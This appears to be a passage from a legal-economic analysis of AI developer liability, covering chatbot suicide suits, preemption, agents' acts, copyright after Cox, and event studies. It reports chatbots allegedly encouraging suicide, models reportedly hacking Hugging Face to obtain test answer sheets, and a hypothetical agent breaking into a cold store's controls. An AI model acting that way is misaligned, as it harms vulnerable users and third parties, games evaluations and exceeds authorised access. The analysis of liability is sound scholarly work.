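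Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the later settlement was on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman's (2026) *Is Your AI a “Guilty Party” in Civil and Criminal Cases?*

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a San Francisco case, Adam Raine's parents bring both strict liability and negligence claims. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that it failed to disengage from their son in a crisis, and that OpenAI's efforts to keep users engaged conflicted with its safety protocols. Arnold & Porter reported that, as of February 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused their son's death.

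A California judge may decide whether ChatGPT is a product in many families' lawsuits at once. In February 2026 the state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI whose claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The heading on the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), describes the claims and doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Lawyers filed four more suits there in October and expect them to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If the case reached the California Court of Appeal, a published decision there would bind every trial court in the state.

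Federal judges may rule on whether an AI model is a product while state litigation is still pending. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal wrongful death suit, while a related state case proceeded. Both cases include strict liability and negligence claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

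The federal suits over the shooting at Florida State University raise the question of whether an AI model is a product under Florida law. Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of a man who died, accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, and also of negligence, gross negligence and negligent entrustment, which means handing something to a person unfit to use it. According to Rinkerman, she also points out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product. This is weak evidence, because businesses use the word loosely, as banks do when they call mortgages products.

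### Features or whole systems

Conway's approach resembles the one a federal judge in California took in 2023, in the social media addiction suits. She considered each feature the claimants criticised, without deciding whether a whole platform was a product, and asked whether people distribute and use that feature much as they would a physical object. A parental lock in an app, for instance, does a similar job to a child-proof cap on a medicine bottle.

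Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the parallel state cases, reached the opposite result in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, holding that social media platforms are services. According to SCOCAblog, she reasoned that the platforms are intangible and that people use them too differently for the usual tests of a defect to work. In *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over children who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the claims at that early stage.

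SCOCAblog argues that the whole platform is the product. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and a platform's software is the same for everyone even though each feed is different. The argument fits language models fairly well, since a developer runs the same weights for millions of people, and a medicine is still a product even though patients react to it differently. Developers can answer that the user was hurt by a reply written for one person in one conversation, which looks more like a counsellor's advice than a product.

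Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts in the recent decisions ask whether a design behaves like something that product liability law already regulates. The table shows how the two approaches might apply to a chatbot.

| What the claimant criticises | Feature by feature | Whole chatbot as a product |
|---|---|---|
| No age check or parental controls | Probably a product claim | Product claim |
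| No automatic response to a crisis | Probably a product claim | Product claim |
| Training that makes the model agree with users | Uncertain | Product claim |
| One false or cruel sentence | Probably not | Uncertain, because of the cases on ideas |

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm whatever a user says, is hard to classify as either product design or speech. It results from training, which makes it look like a design choice, but users encounter it only as words. Hilbert writes that when a chatbot encourages a suicidal child, the speech is the harm, and that there is no clear basis for separating the speech from the product.

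The choice of approach also affects how many developers a ruling would affect. A ruling on age checks matters to companies with consumer apps but hardly at all to one that sells model access to banks. A ruling that the model itself is a product would apply to both. It could also apply to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. That developer would struggle to call itself a service provider because it has no contact with users after the download.

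### Two tests for one chatbot

Suppose a court has decided that Wren, an invented companion chatbot, is a product. Over several weeks, a 19-year-old user tells Wren that he wants to die. Wren agrees that nobody would miss him and never suggests that he talk to anyone. He kills himself, and his parents sue for defective design. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a comparable claim in one of the California suits, in which Zane Shamblin's family alleges that an upgrade to ChatGPT caused the 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide.

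Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The parents might not need an engineer's testimony to prove this. They could show jurors the conversations and argue that nobody expects a companion app to encourage suicide.

Wren's developer could reply that ordinary users know chatbots make mistakes, and that the app warns them. It could also argue that jurors should not use this test. The California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only when everyday experience tells people how safely a product should perform. Most people have a firm view of what a chatbot should never write to a suicidal teenager, but they know much less about how reliably a developer can prevent it.

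The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Under the Restatement (Third), the parents would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that Wren was not reasonably safe without it. California's rule is more favorable to claimants because once the parents prove that the design caused the death, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

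Claimants in the real suits propose alternatives such as firmly refusing to discuss self-harm and automatically disengaging in a crisis. Suppose Wren's developer could have added a safeguard that detects suicidal plans, stops the role play and refers the user to a crisis line. Running it would cost $10 million a year. It would also interrupt four million harmless conversations a year, including those of novelists and nurses, and each interruption would cost the user $5. The total cost would be $30 million a year.

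If the safeguard would prevent six deaths a year, which the court values at $10 million each, its benefit is $60 million and Wren is defective without it. If it would prevent only two, the benefit is $20 million and the developer wins. Wren's value to lonely people counts only to the extent that the safeguard would reduce it.

Real juries rarely work from such clear figures, and experts would disagree most about the number of deaths. Ending the conversation abruptly might even leave some suicidal users worse off. The risk is easier to establish. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert converts to 630,000 people. That estimate helps claimants argue that OpenAI could foresee the danger, but it doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT made worse.

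The two tests can give different results for a careful developer. If Wren's developer had tested the app thoroughly and no workable safeguard existed, it would have a strong defence when the court weighed risks against benefits, but it could still lose under the consumer expectations test.

### What a claimant still has to prove

A claimant who wins on classification and defect must still prove causation. Arnold & Porter, which writes from the defence side, expects companies to point to the user's earlier mental illness, other stresses and attempts to get round safeguards. The feature-by-feature approach makes causation harder to prove, because the claimant must connect the injury to the particular feature at fault. Wren's lack of an age check, for example, can't have caused the death of a 19-year-old whom the check would have let in.

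Causation is even harder to prove when someone else commits a crime. OpenAI argues in the Florida suits that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it, and a knife isn't defective just because someone stabs a stranger with it. The estate answers that ChatGPT did more than a knife does. According to Claims Journal, the estate alleges that the gunman discussed mass shootings and his weapons with ChatGPT over several months, and that the chatbot never flagged the conversations.

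Some states also require a physical injury. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims in *De Leon v. DraftKings* that the gambling company's design had made customers addicted. According to Arnold & Porter, the judge held that New York law requires physical injury for product liability. A suicide meets that requirement, but months of delusions or emotional dependence might not. The decision is a trial judge's reading of New York law, so it does little to protect OpenAI in California.

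Product liability also excludes most purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot sue in tort when a product damages only itself, and must rely on its contract instead. The ruling applied maritime law, but most states have a similar rule. A taxpayer who pays a penalty after following a chatbot's advice would therefore have no product claim. If a coding model deleted a company's records, the company might argue that the data was separate property, though it is unclear whether data counts.

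This limit greatly affects developers' exposure because businesses use AI models mainly for office work, where mistakes tend to cost money without injuring anyone. Even if courts ruled that every model is a product, contract law would still govern most of those losses.

### Legislation in Europe and the United States

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lists software as a product, so liability under it doesn't depend on whether software is tangible. Its recitals, the explanatory text at the start, mention AI systems and cover software that people use through the cloud. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so a model released in November 2026 remains under the old rules unless its developer later modifies it substantially.

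Hyperdimensional writes that the European rules do not apply to AI systems. That seems to confuse the directive with a separate proposal on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025.

Claimants under the directive don't have to prove carelessness. They can recover for medically recognised psychological harm, which New York law might exclude, and for the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial loss. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer then has to rebut the presumption.

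European law has a case similar to the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper column mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the printed paper as an object. The new directive's recitals also state that information is not a product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the reader would argue that the software was defective, and the developer would argue that the advice was information. The directive does not clearly settle this question.

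Some countries may miss the deadline, as often happens with EU directives. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, although judges must interpret existing law to match it where they can. For a time, different rules could apply to the same chatbot in neighbouring countries.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify certain AI systems as products and allow claims for negligent design, failure to warn and strict liability against both developers and the companies that deploy their models. The law firm Arnold & Porter called its passage uncertain in February 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

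The Act would set one federal rule on a question that each state now decides for itself, though under *Landgraf* it would normally apply only to conduct after its enactment. Even if it doesn't pass, it could influence lawsuits. Arnold & Porter expects claimants to cite such bills as evidence that the risks were foreseeable. Developers could argue that Congress would not need a statute to make AI systems products if they already were.

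| Test | US state law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the question open? | Yes, trial judges disagree about apps and platforms | Not for software in general, but possibly for a chatbot's advice |
| Do developers share the facts? | Widely, if the model is the product; less so, if each feature is | The same |
| How many courts must follow? | Those of one state at a time | Those of every member state, if the EU's highest court rules |
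| Does it reach past conduct? | Usually, though state courts can limit a new rule | No, only products placed on the market after the deadline |
| How large are the damages? | Large for deaths and serious injuries, and sometimes punitive | Compensation for injury, property and data |
| Can developers avoid it? | By safer design, but rarely by contract | The same |

### How much the label matters

The claimant in *K.G.M.* lost the argument about classification, and Kuhl's ruling kept strict liability from the jury. The claimant still won the case in March 2026, when the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they had designed their platforms. According to Hilbert, the jury also found "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded punitive damages.

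Developers can face large claims that have little to do with whether a model is a product. When eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, they mainly accused it of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A company can mislead customers about a service as easily as about a product. In *Garcia*, Conway also let the negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that its makers could control.

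This evidence supports the view that labeling an AI model a product matters little. In the factor model, a developer's exposure to the product question is only the amount that strict liability would add to what it would already owe for negligence. The table gives an invented example in which two developers each face 1,000 claims worth $1 million apiece.

| | Claims won on negligence alone | Claims won if strict liability is also available | Exposure to the product question |
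|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | 30%, or $300 million | 33%, or $330 million | $30 million |
| Careful developer | 5%, or $50 million | 15%, or $150 million | $100 million |

A ruling that AI models are products would raise the careless developer's liability costs by a tenth and triple the careful developer's. Strict liability adds little for the careless developer, who would have lost a negligence suit anyway, and more for the careful one, whose product a jury might find unsafe even though nobody at the company did anything wrong.

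Whether a model is a product could also matter more to a developer with many business customers than to one that runs its own chatbot and has a direct relationship with its users. In a negligence case, a company that only supplied a model to an app maker can argue that it owed the app's users no duty. Under strict liability, a claimant can instead try to prove that the model was a defective component.

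Negligence claims can fail too. The mushroom eaters in *Winter* also sued for negligence and lost, because the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. If appeals courts treat a chatbot's answers as ideas, product liability and negligence claims over those answers could both fail, while claims about age checks and missing safeguards could succeed under either theory.

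## Preemption, agents' acts and contributory infringement as further candidates

Negligence and product liability claims against AI developers mostly arise under state law, so Congress could make many of the disputes over them irrelevant by overriding that law. Such an override, called preemption, could change every developer's expected liability at once. Courts also still have to decide who is liable when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, and when a developer is liable for a user's copyright infringement.

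### How federal law can displace state claims

Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides, and the exact wording can decide whether injury claims survive. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a widower sued an engine maker after an unguarded propeller killed his wife. A federal statute barred states from enforcing their own boat safety "law or regulation", but the Supreme Court held that those words did not cover suits for damages. Courts have read bans on state "requirements" more broadly, including in medical-device and pesticide cases. A family's negligence suit over a chatbot could therefore depend on which of these terms a federal AI statute used.

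Implied preemption does not require such a clause. Courts find it when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, when state law obstructs a federal purpose, or when federal regulation leaves no room for state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Federal rules had let manufacturers choose among several restraints, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that her suit would obstruct the regulator's plan to introduce a mix of devices gradually. The Court reached this result even though the statute said that complying with a federal standard did not exempt a company from ordinary injury claims.

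AI developers can make little use of either argument today, because Congress has not passed a statute on the safety of advanced models. A federal decision not to regulate would not help them much. In *Sprietsma*, the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, and the Court held that this decision did not preempt state claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a December 2025 executive order that sought a national AI policy, but a president cannot override state injury law by executive order alone.

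Congress has limited the liability of whole industries before. In 2005 it barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, and told courts to dismiss those already pending. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it capped the airlines' liability for them at the amount of their insurance coverage. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill on AI, is narrower. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would override state claims against a qualifying developer over errors that arise when professionals use its product to serve clients, with exceptions for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

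A cap mainly helps developers that face a few very large claims. Suppose a developer expects to lose 1,000 claims, of which 990 are worth $200,000 each and ten are worth $50 million each. It would owe $698 million. A cap of $1 million per claim would reduce that to $208 million without changing the 990 smaller awards, while full preemption would reduce it to zero.

### Federal and state proposals

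In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as largely preserving state authority over deployment and consumer uses. A court would struggle to apply that division to an injury suit. A parent's claim that training made a chatbot too agreeable concerns development, while a parent's claim about a missing age check concerns deployment.

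Two Senate drafts combined preemption with new duties for developers. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would impose a duty of care and override certain state AI rules. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the bill would also let states go further, and that its savings clause, which lists what the bill leaves alone, may preserve much general state law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care and a broader override of state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a bill could raise developers' liability where state courts had recognised no duty and lower it where state law was stricter.

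In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must preempt state law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks its sweeping preemption makes it harmful on balance. The patchwork argument is stronger for reporting rules than for injury law. Car makers, for example, have sold the same models in all fifty states for decades while juries in different states applied different tests for a defect.

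The main federal bills no longer try to preempt stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three that they consider serious as of 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

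Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A developer whose model had passed the government's tests might still cite *Geier* and argue that a jury verdict would obstruct the regulator's judgment. That argument looks weak for a law that sets minimum standards. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue over a drug's warning label, even though the federal regulator had approved the label.

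Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such rules do little for an injured person unless a court treats a violation as evidence of negligence.

Other state measures create liability directly. Under a California law in force since January 2026, people injured by a companion chatbot company's violation of the law's safety rules can sue the company for at least $1,000 per violation. A Florida bill introduced for the 2026 session proposed to let minors sue companies that gave them companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent.

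A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would go much further by making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. It would also allow class actions, void contracts that make others cover the developer's liability, and give claimants six years from discovering the injury to sue. If one state adopted the bill, it would cover only some of a developer's users, but a single catastrophe there could cost more than thousands of ordinary claims.

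### Who is responsible for an agent's acts

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing websites or running code, and chooses many of the steps itself. Three parties might be responsible for those steps: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a product or business, and the user who gave the instruction.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the first federal appeals decision on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents came in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. The CFAA, the main federal hacking statute, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can search for and buy goods on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool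 or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the CFAA in November 2025.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop. She relied on a Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation.

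The Ninth Circuit vacated her order on 4 August. It held that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It found Amazon's claim under California's equivalent statute unlikely to succeed for the same reason. The court observed that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Those facts could have supported the opposite conclusion, since Perplexity's servers determined each click.

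The decision is narrower than a rule that users are responsible for their agents. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court did not rule out that a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, and it ruled on a preliminary injunction, before a trial. Congress could settle this dispute by statute. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require covered platforms to admit agents that customers have authorised, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

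Amazon complained about an agent that did what its user wanted, and the Ninth Circuit's answer works less well for an agent that does something nobody requested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get answer sheets for a test of their hacking skills (Semafor, *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*). There was no customer to treat as the intruder, and the hacking statute requires intent, which is difficult to prove when no employee meant the attack to happen. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

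Weil's warning is most convincing for criminal law and the hacking statute. A victim can also sue under ordinary state law, which offers two obvious models for deciding who pays. One is agency law, which makes a person or company liable for what others do on its behalf, so an employer must pay for a delivery driver's careless crash even if it trained and supervised the driver well. The other is negligence, which makes each company liable only for its own lack of care.

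Agency law fits AI agents awkwardly. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of its user, because only a person can legally be an agent. An employer's liability for an employee's act also depends on the employee having done something wrong, and courts have not settled what counts as carelessness by a model. A company can still be liable when the software it uses is treated as a tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

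Suppose a property company tells an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill. The company's building shares an electricity supply with the cold store next door, so the agent breaks into the store's control system and switches off the freezers, and $2 million of food spoils. The table shows who would pay the cold store.

| Rule | Everyone took reasonable care | Developer skipped standard safety tests |
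|---|---|---|
| Agent treated like the property company's employee | Property company | Property company, which could then seek money from the developer |
| Negligence | Nobody | Developer |
| Developer liable regardless of care | Developer | Developer |

The first column matters most for developers as a group, because a careful developer owes nothing under two of the rules and $2 million under the third. The liability in the second column depends mainly on what the individual company did.

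Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it acted carefully or could not have foreseen the event. Negligence law, like product liability law, also often excludes purely financial loss, which will be a problem for many victims of hacking.

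Federal proposals on agents range from negligence to strict liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Their bill also covers companies that operate agents and includes criminal liability, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The SAFE draft's rule on unintended actions seems closer to Trahan's approach. The White House prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". His principle would make developers pay in some cases where existing law might not.

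Developers and deployers can divide the cost between themselves by contract. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers routinely pass liability this way to businesses that have little ability to test the underlying models. But such a contract would not bind the cold store, and a small deployer might be unable to pay.

### When a user infringes copyright

Contributory infringement makes one party liable for helping another infringe. For decades, many courts asked whether the defendant knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. That test put AI developers at risk of liability, since they know that some users ask for song lyrics or pictures of film characters, which their models supply.

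The Supreme Court replaced the earlier test for contributory infringement with a much stricter one in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of its customers' piracy. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), they argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded $1 billion. The federal appeals court ordered a new decision on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement.

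All nine justices ruled for Cox, and seven joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. They held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. A provider is no longer liable just because it knew about piracy and did too little to stop it. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion for keeping other forms of secondary liability.

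No AI company was a party to *Cox*, but the ruling binds every court that hears a contributory claim against one. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes the ruling's potential implications for generative AI. The ruling weakens an argument that news publishers are already using against OpenAI and Microsoft. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the publishers' contributory claims proceed because they had plausibly alleged that the companies knew of users' infringement. After *Cox*, the publishers need evidence of intent.

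A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so its developer should usually defeat the claim that it tailored the service to infringement. A company would have more trouble if it fine-tuned a model to imitate one studio's characters or advertised how well its model reproduced them. The liability that remains under *Cox* therefore depends largely on each company's own products and marketing.

*Cox* does not protect a developer that infringes directly, because direct infringement requires no intent. Cox's network only carried songs from other people's computers, but a chatbot that writes out a song's lyrics supplies the words itself, so a publisher can argue that the developer made the copy. The developer will answer that the user made it by asking for it. In 2008 the Second Circuit accepted a similar argument for a cable company's remote video recorder, holding that the customer who pressed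 the button made the recording. But that customer chose an existing programme, whereas a user who asks for a pirate story may receive a close copy of a novel without wanting one.

Suppose a model's users have produced infringing copies of 10,000 works, and a court would award $30,000 for each, or $300 million. Assume there is a 20% chance that courts will treat the developer as the copier. Assume also that if they treat the users as the copiers instead, the developer's chance of losing on contributory infringement was 50% before *Cox* and is 5% after it.

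| | Before *Cox* | After *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| Developer made the copies | $60 million | $60 million |
| Users made the copies and the developer contributed | $120 million | $12 million |
| Total expected liability | $180 million | $72 million |

The ruling cuts expected liability by 60%, and most of the rest now depends on who makes the copy. A developer that publishes its model's weights gains more from *Cox* because its users run the model on their own computers, so it has a much better argument that it did not copy anything when they produced the output.

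Copyright owners can also claim vicarious liability, which applies when a defendant profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The appeals court had rejected that claim against Cox because ordinary subscription fees were not profits from piracy. A developer that runs its own chatbot has more control than an internet provider because it can filter the model's output, but copyright owners would still have to prove that the developer profited directly from the infringement.

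### Breadth and size

The answers to the six tests differ most on whether the question is still open and on who would answer it.

| Test | Preemption | Agents' acts | Contributory infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question open? | Yes, but mainly for Congress | Yes, one appeals court has ruled on one statute | Mostly closed by *Cox*, except for who makes the copy |
| Do developers share the facts? | Yes, almost all face state claims | Widely, though permissions and safeguards differ | Partly, since filters and marketing differ |
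| How many courts must follow? | All of them | Those in one circuit on hacking law, one state at a time on injury claims | All of them |
| Does it reach past conduct? | Only if Congress clearly provides for it | Rulings usually do, new statutes usually don't | Yes, within filing deadlines |
| How large are the damages? | As large as the state claims it would remove | Potentially very large, with few awards so far | Up to $150,000 per work if wilful |
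| Can developers avoid it? | There is nothing to avoid, since it reduces liability | Partly, by limiting what agents can do | Largely, by filtering output and not promoting infringement |

Preemption is the broadest of the three because it would affect every developer with users in the United States and could also make the product question irrelevant. Agents' acts rank second. The leading developers all sell models that can act for users, but a company whose model only writes text has little exposure, and the states may answer the question differently. Contributory infringement was nearly as broad as preemption until March 2026, but it now ranks last because the Supreme Court has answered most of the question nationwide.

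Ranking the three by size gives the same order, with preemption first, agents' acts second and contributory infringement third. A statute that removed all state injury claims would remove most claims over agents too, so it would almost certainly affect state-law liability at least as much as they could. Agents' acts rank above contributory infringement because one intrusion into a hospital or power network could cost more than a large copyright award, but this ranking is based on possible events, and hardly any judgments support it. Preemption on this scale would also require Congress to pass a provision that none of the three main bills now contains. Over the next year or two, decisions about agents therefore seem more likely than preemption to change what developers expect to pay.

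## How an event study measures a legal surprise

Nobody can observe a company's expected liability directly, but investors have to estimate it when they trade the company's shares, because money paid to claimants never reaches shareholders. If a court ruling makes liability more likely, the company's value should fall by roughly the increase in expected costs. An event study estimates how much of a price change came from the event.

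*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method to a 1933 study of stock splits and dates its modern form to the late 1960s. The method assumes that investors react quickly to news, so a researcher can measure a ruling's effect within days instead of waiting years for the resulting lawsuits to end.

### The calculation

The researcher first identifies the day investors learned of the ruling. If the court published its opinion after the stock market closed, the researcher uses the next trading day. Researchers who are unsure of the timing usually include both days.

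They then estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market, using earlier data, often from 120 to 250 trading days. The data stop before the event so that the ruling can't affect the estimate of normal behaviour. The usual equation is called the market model:

R_it = a_i + b_i·R_mt + e_it

R_it is the return on company i's shares on day t, R_mt is the return on a broad market index, and e_it is the part of the return that the market doesn't explain. The slope b_i is the share's market beta, which is unrelated to the exposure b_ik in the factor model. The abnormal return on the event day is the actual return minus the predicted return, a_i + b_i·R_mt.

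Suppose Tessera, the invented developer that lost to the novelist Marlow, is worth $200 billion, with a = 0 and b = 1.2. On the day of the ruling, the market falls by 1% and Tessera's shares fall by 6.2%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −5%, or a loss of $10 billion. The next day's abnormal return is −0.5%, which brings the cumulative abnormal return to −5.5%, or a loss of about $11 billion.

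Share prices also move when nothing important has happened, so the researcher must compare the result with ordinary variation. If Tessera's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or about 2.8%. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. The one-day fall is 2.5 standard deviations, so it is significant. The two-day fall is larger but is only 1.94 standard deviations, so it narrowly misses significance. Each extra day adds noise, even if the ruling has no further effect.

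A ruling can reduce a company's value even if the price movement fails the test. MacKinlay calculates that if an event moves one company's shares by 2%, and ordinary variation is also 2%, the test detects the effect only 17% of the time. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. As *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out, whether a price movement counts as highly unusual depends partly on the researcher's choices.

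### What investors already expected

Like expected liability in the factor model, share prices respond only to the part of a ruling that investors didn't expect. Suppose an adverse ruling would cost a group of developers V = $100 billion, and investors think its probability is p = 0.4. The developers are then already worth p·V, or $40 billion, less than they would be without the lawsuit. If they lose, their value falls by the remaining (1 − p)·V, or $60 billion. If they win, their value rises by $40 billion as the discount disappears.

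| Probability of an adverse ruling | Fall if developers lose | Rise if developers win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.4 | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| 0.95 | $5 billion | $95 billion |

In the last row, a researcher who took the $5 billion fall as the full cost of the ruling would underestimate that cost by a factor of 20. If the developers were worth $5 trillion in total, the fall would be only 0.1% of their value, and no test could distinguish it from an ordinary day's movement. Langer and Lemoine (2020) conclude in *What Were the Odds* that an event study gives only a lower bound on an event's full effect unless researchers know the probability that investors gave it beforehand. That bound can be arbitrarily far below the true effect.

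If the researcher does know the probability, p, they can correct for it by dividing the price change by 1 − p, as Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) do in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*. But when p is high, a small error in it greatly changes the estimate. A $5 billion fall implies a full cost of $100 billion if p was 0.95, but $50 billion if p was 0.9.

Most court decisions change the probability of a final loss without deciding the outcome. If a trial judge's ruling raises that probability from 40% to 50%, the developers' value should fall by a tenth of V, or $10 billion. Snowberg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the 2004 US presidential election. Leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 percentage points, and share prices fell by about 0.7%. Dividing the price drop by the change in probability implies that prices would have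 been 2.3% lower if Bush were certain to lose than if he were certain to win.

A defendant's shares can rise after it loses. *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) gives the example of investors who expect a 75% chance of losing and an award of $5 million, for an expected cost of $3.75 million. If the jury finds the company liable but awards only $1 million, the verdict is good news for shareholders.

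Researchers have two main ways to estimate p. One is to check a prediction market, where people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. A price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. These markets often have few traders, and many events have no contract.

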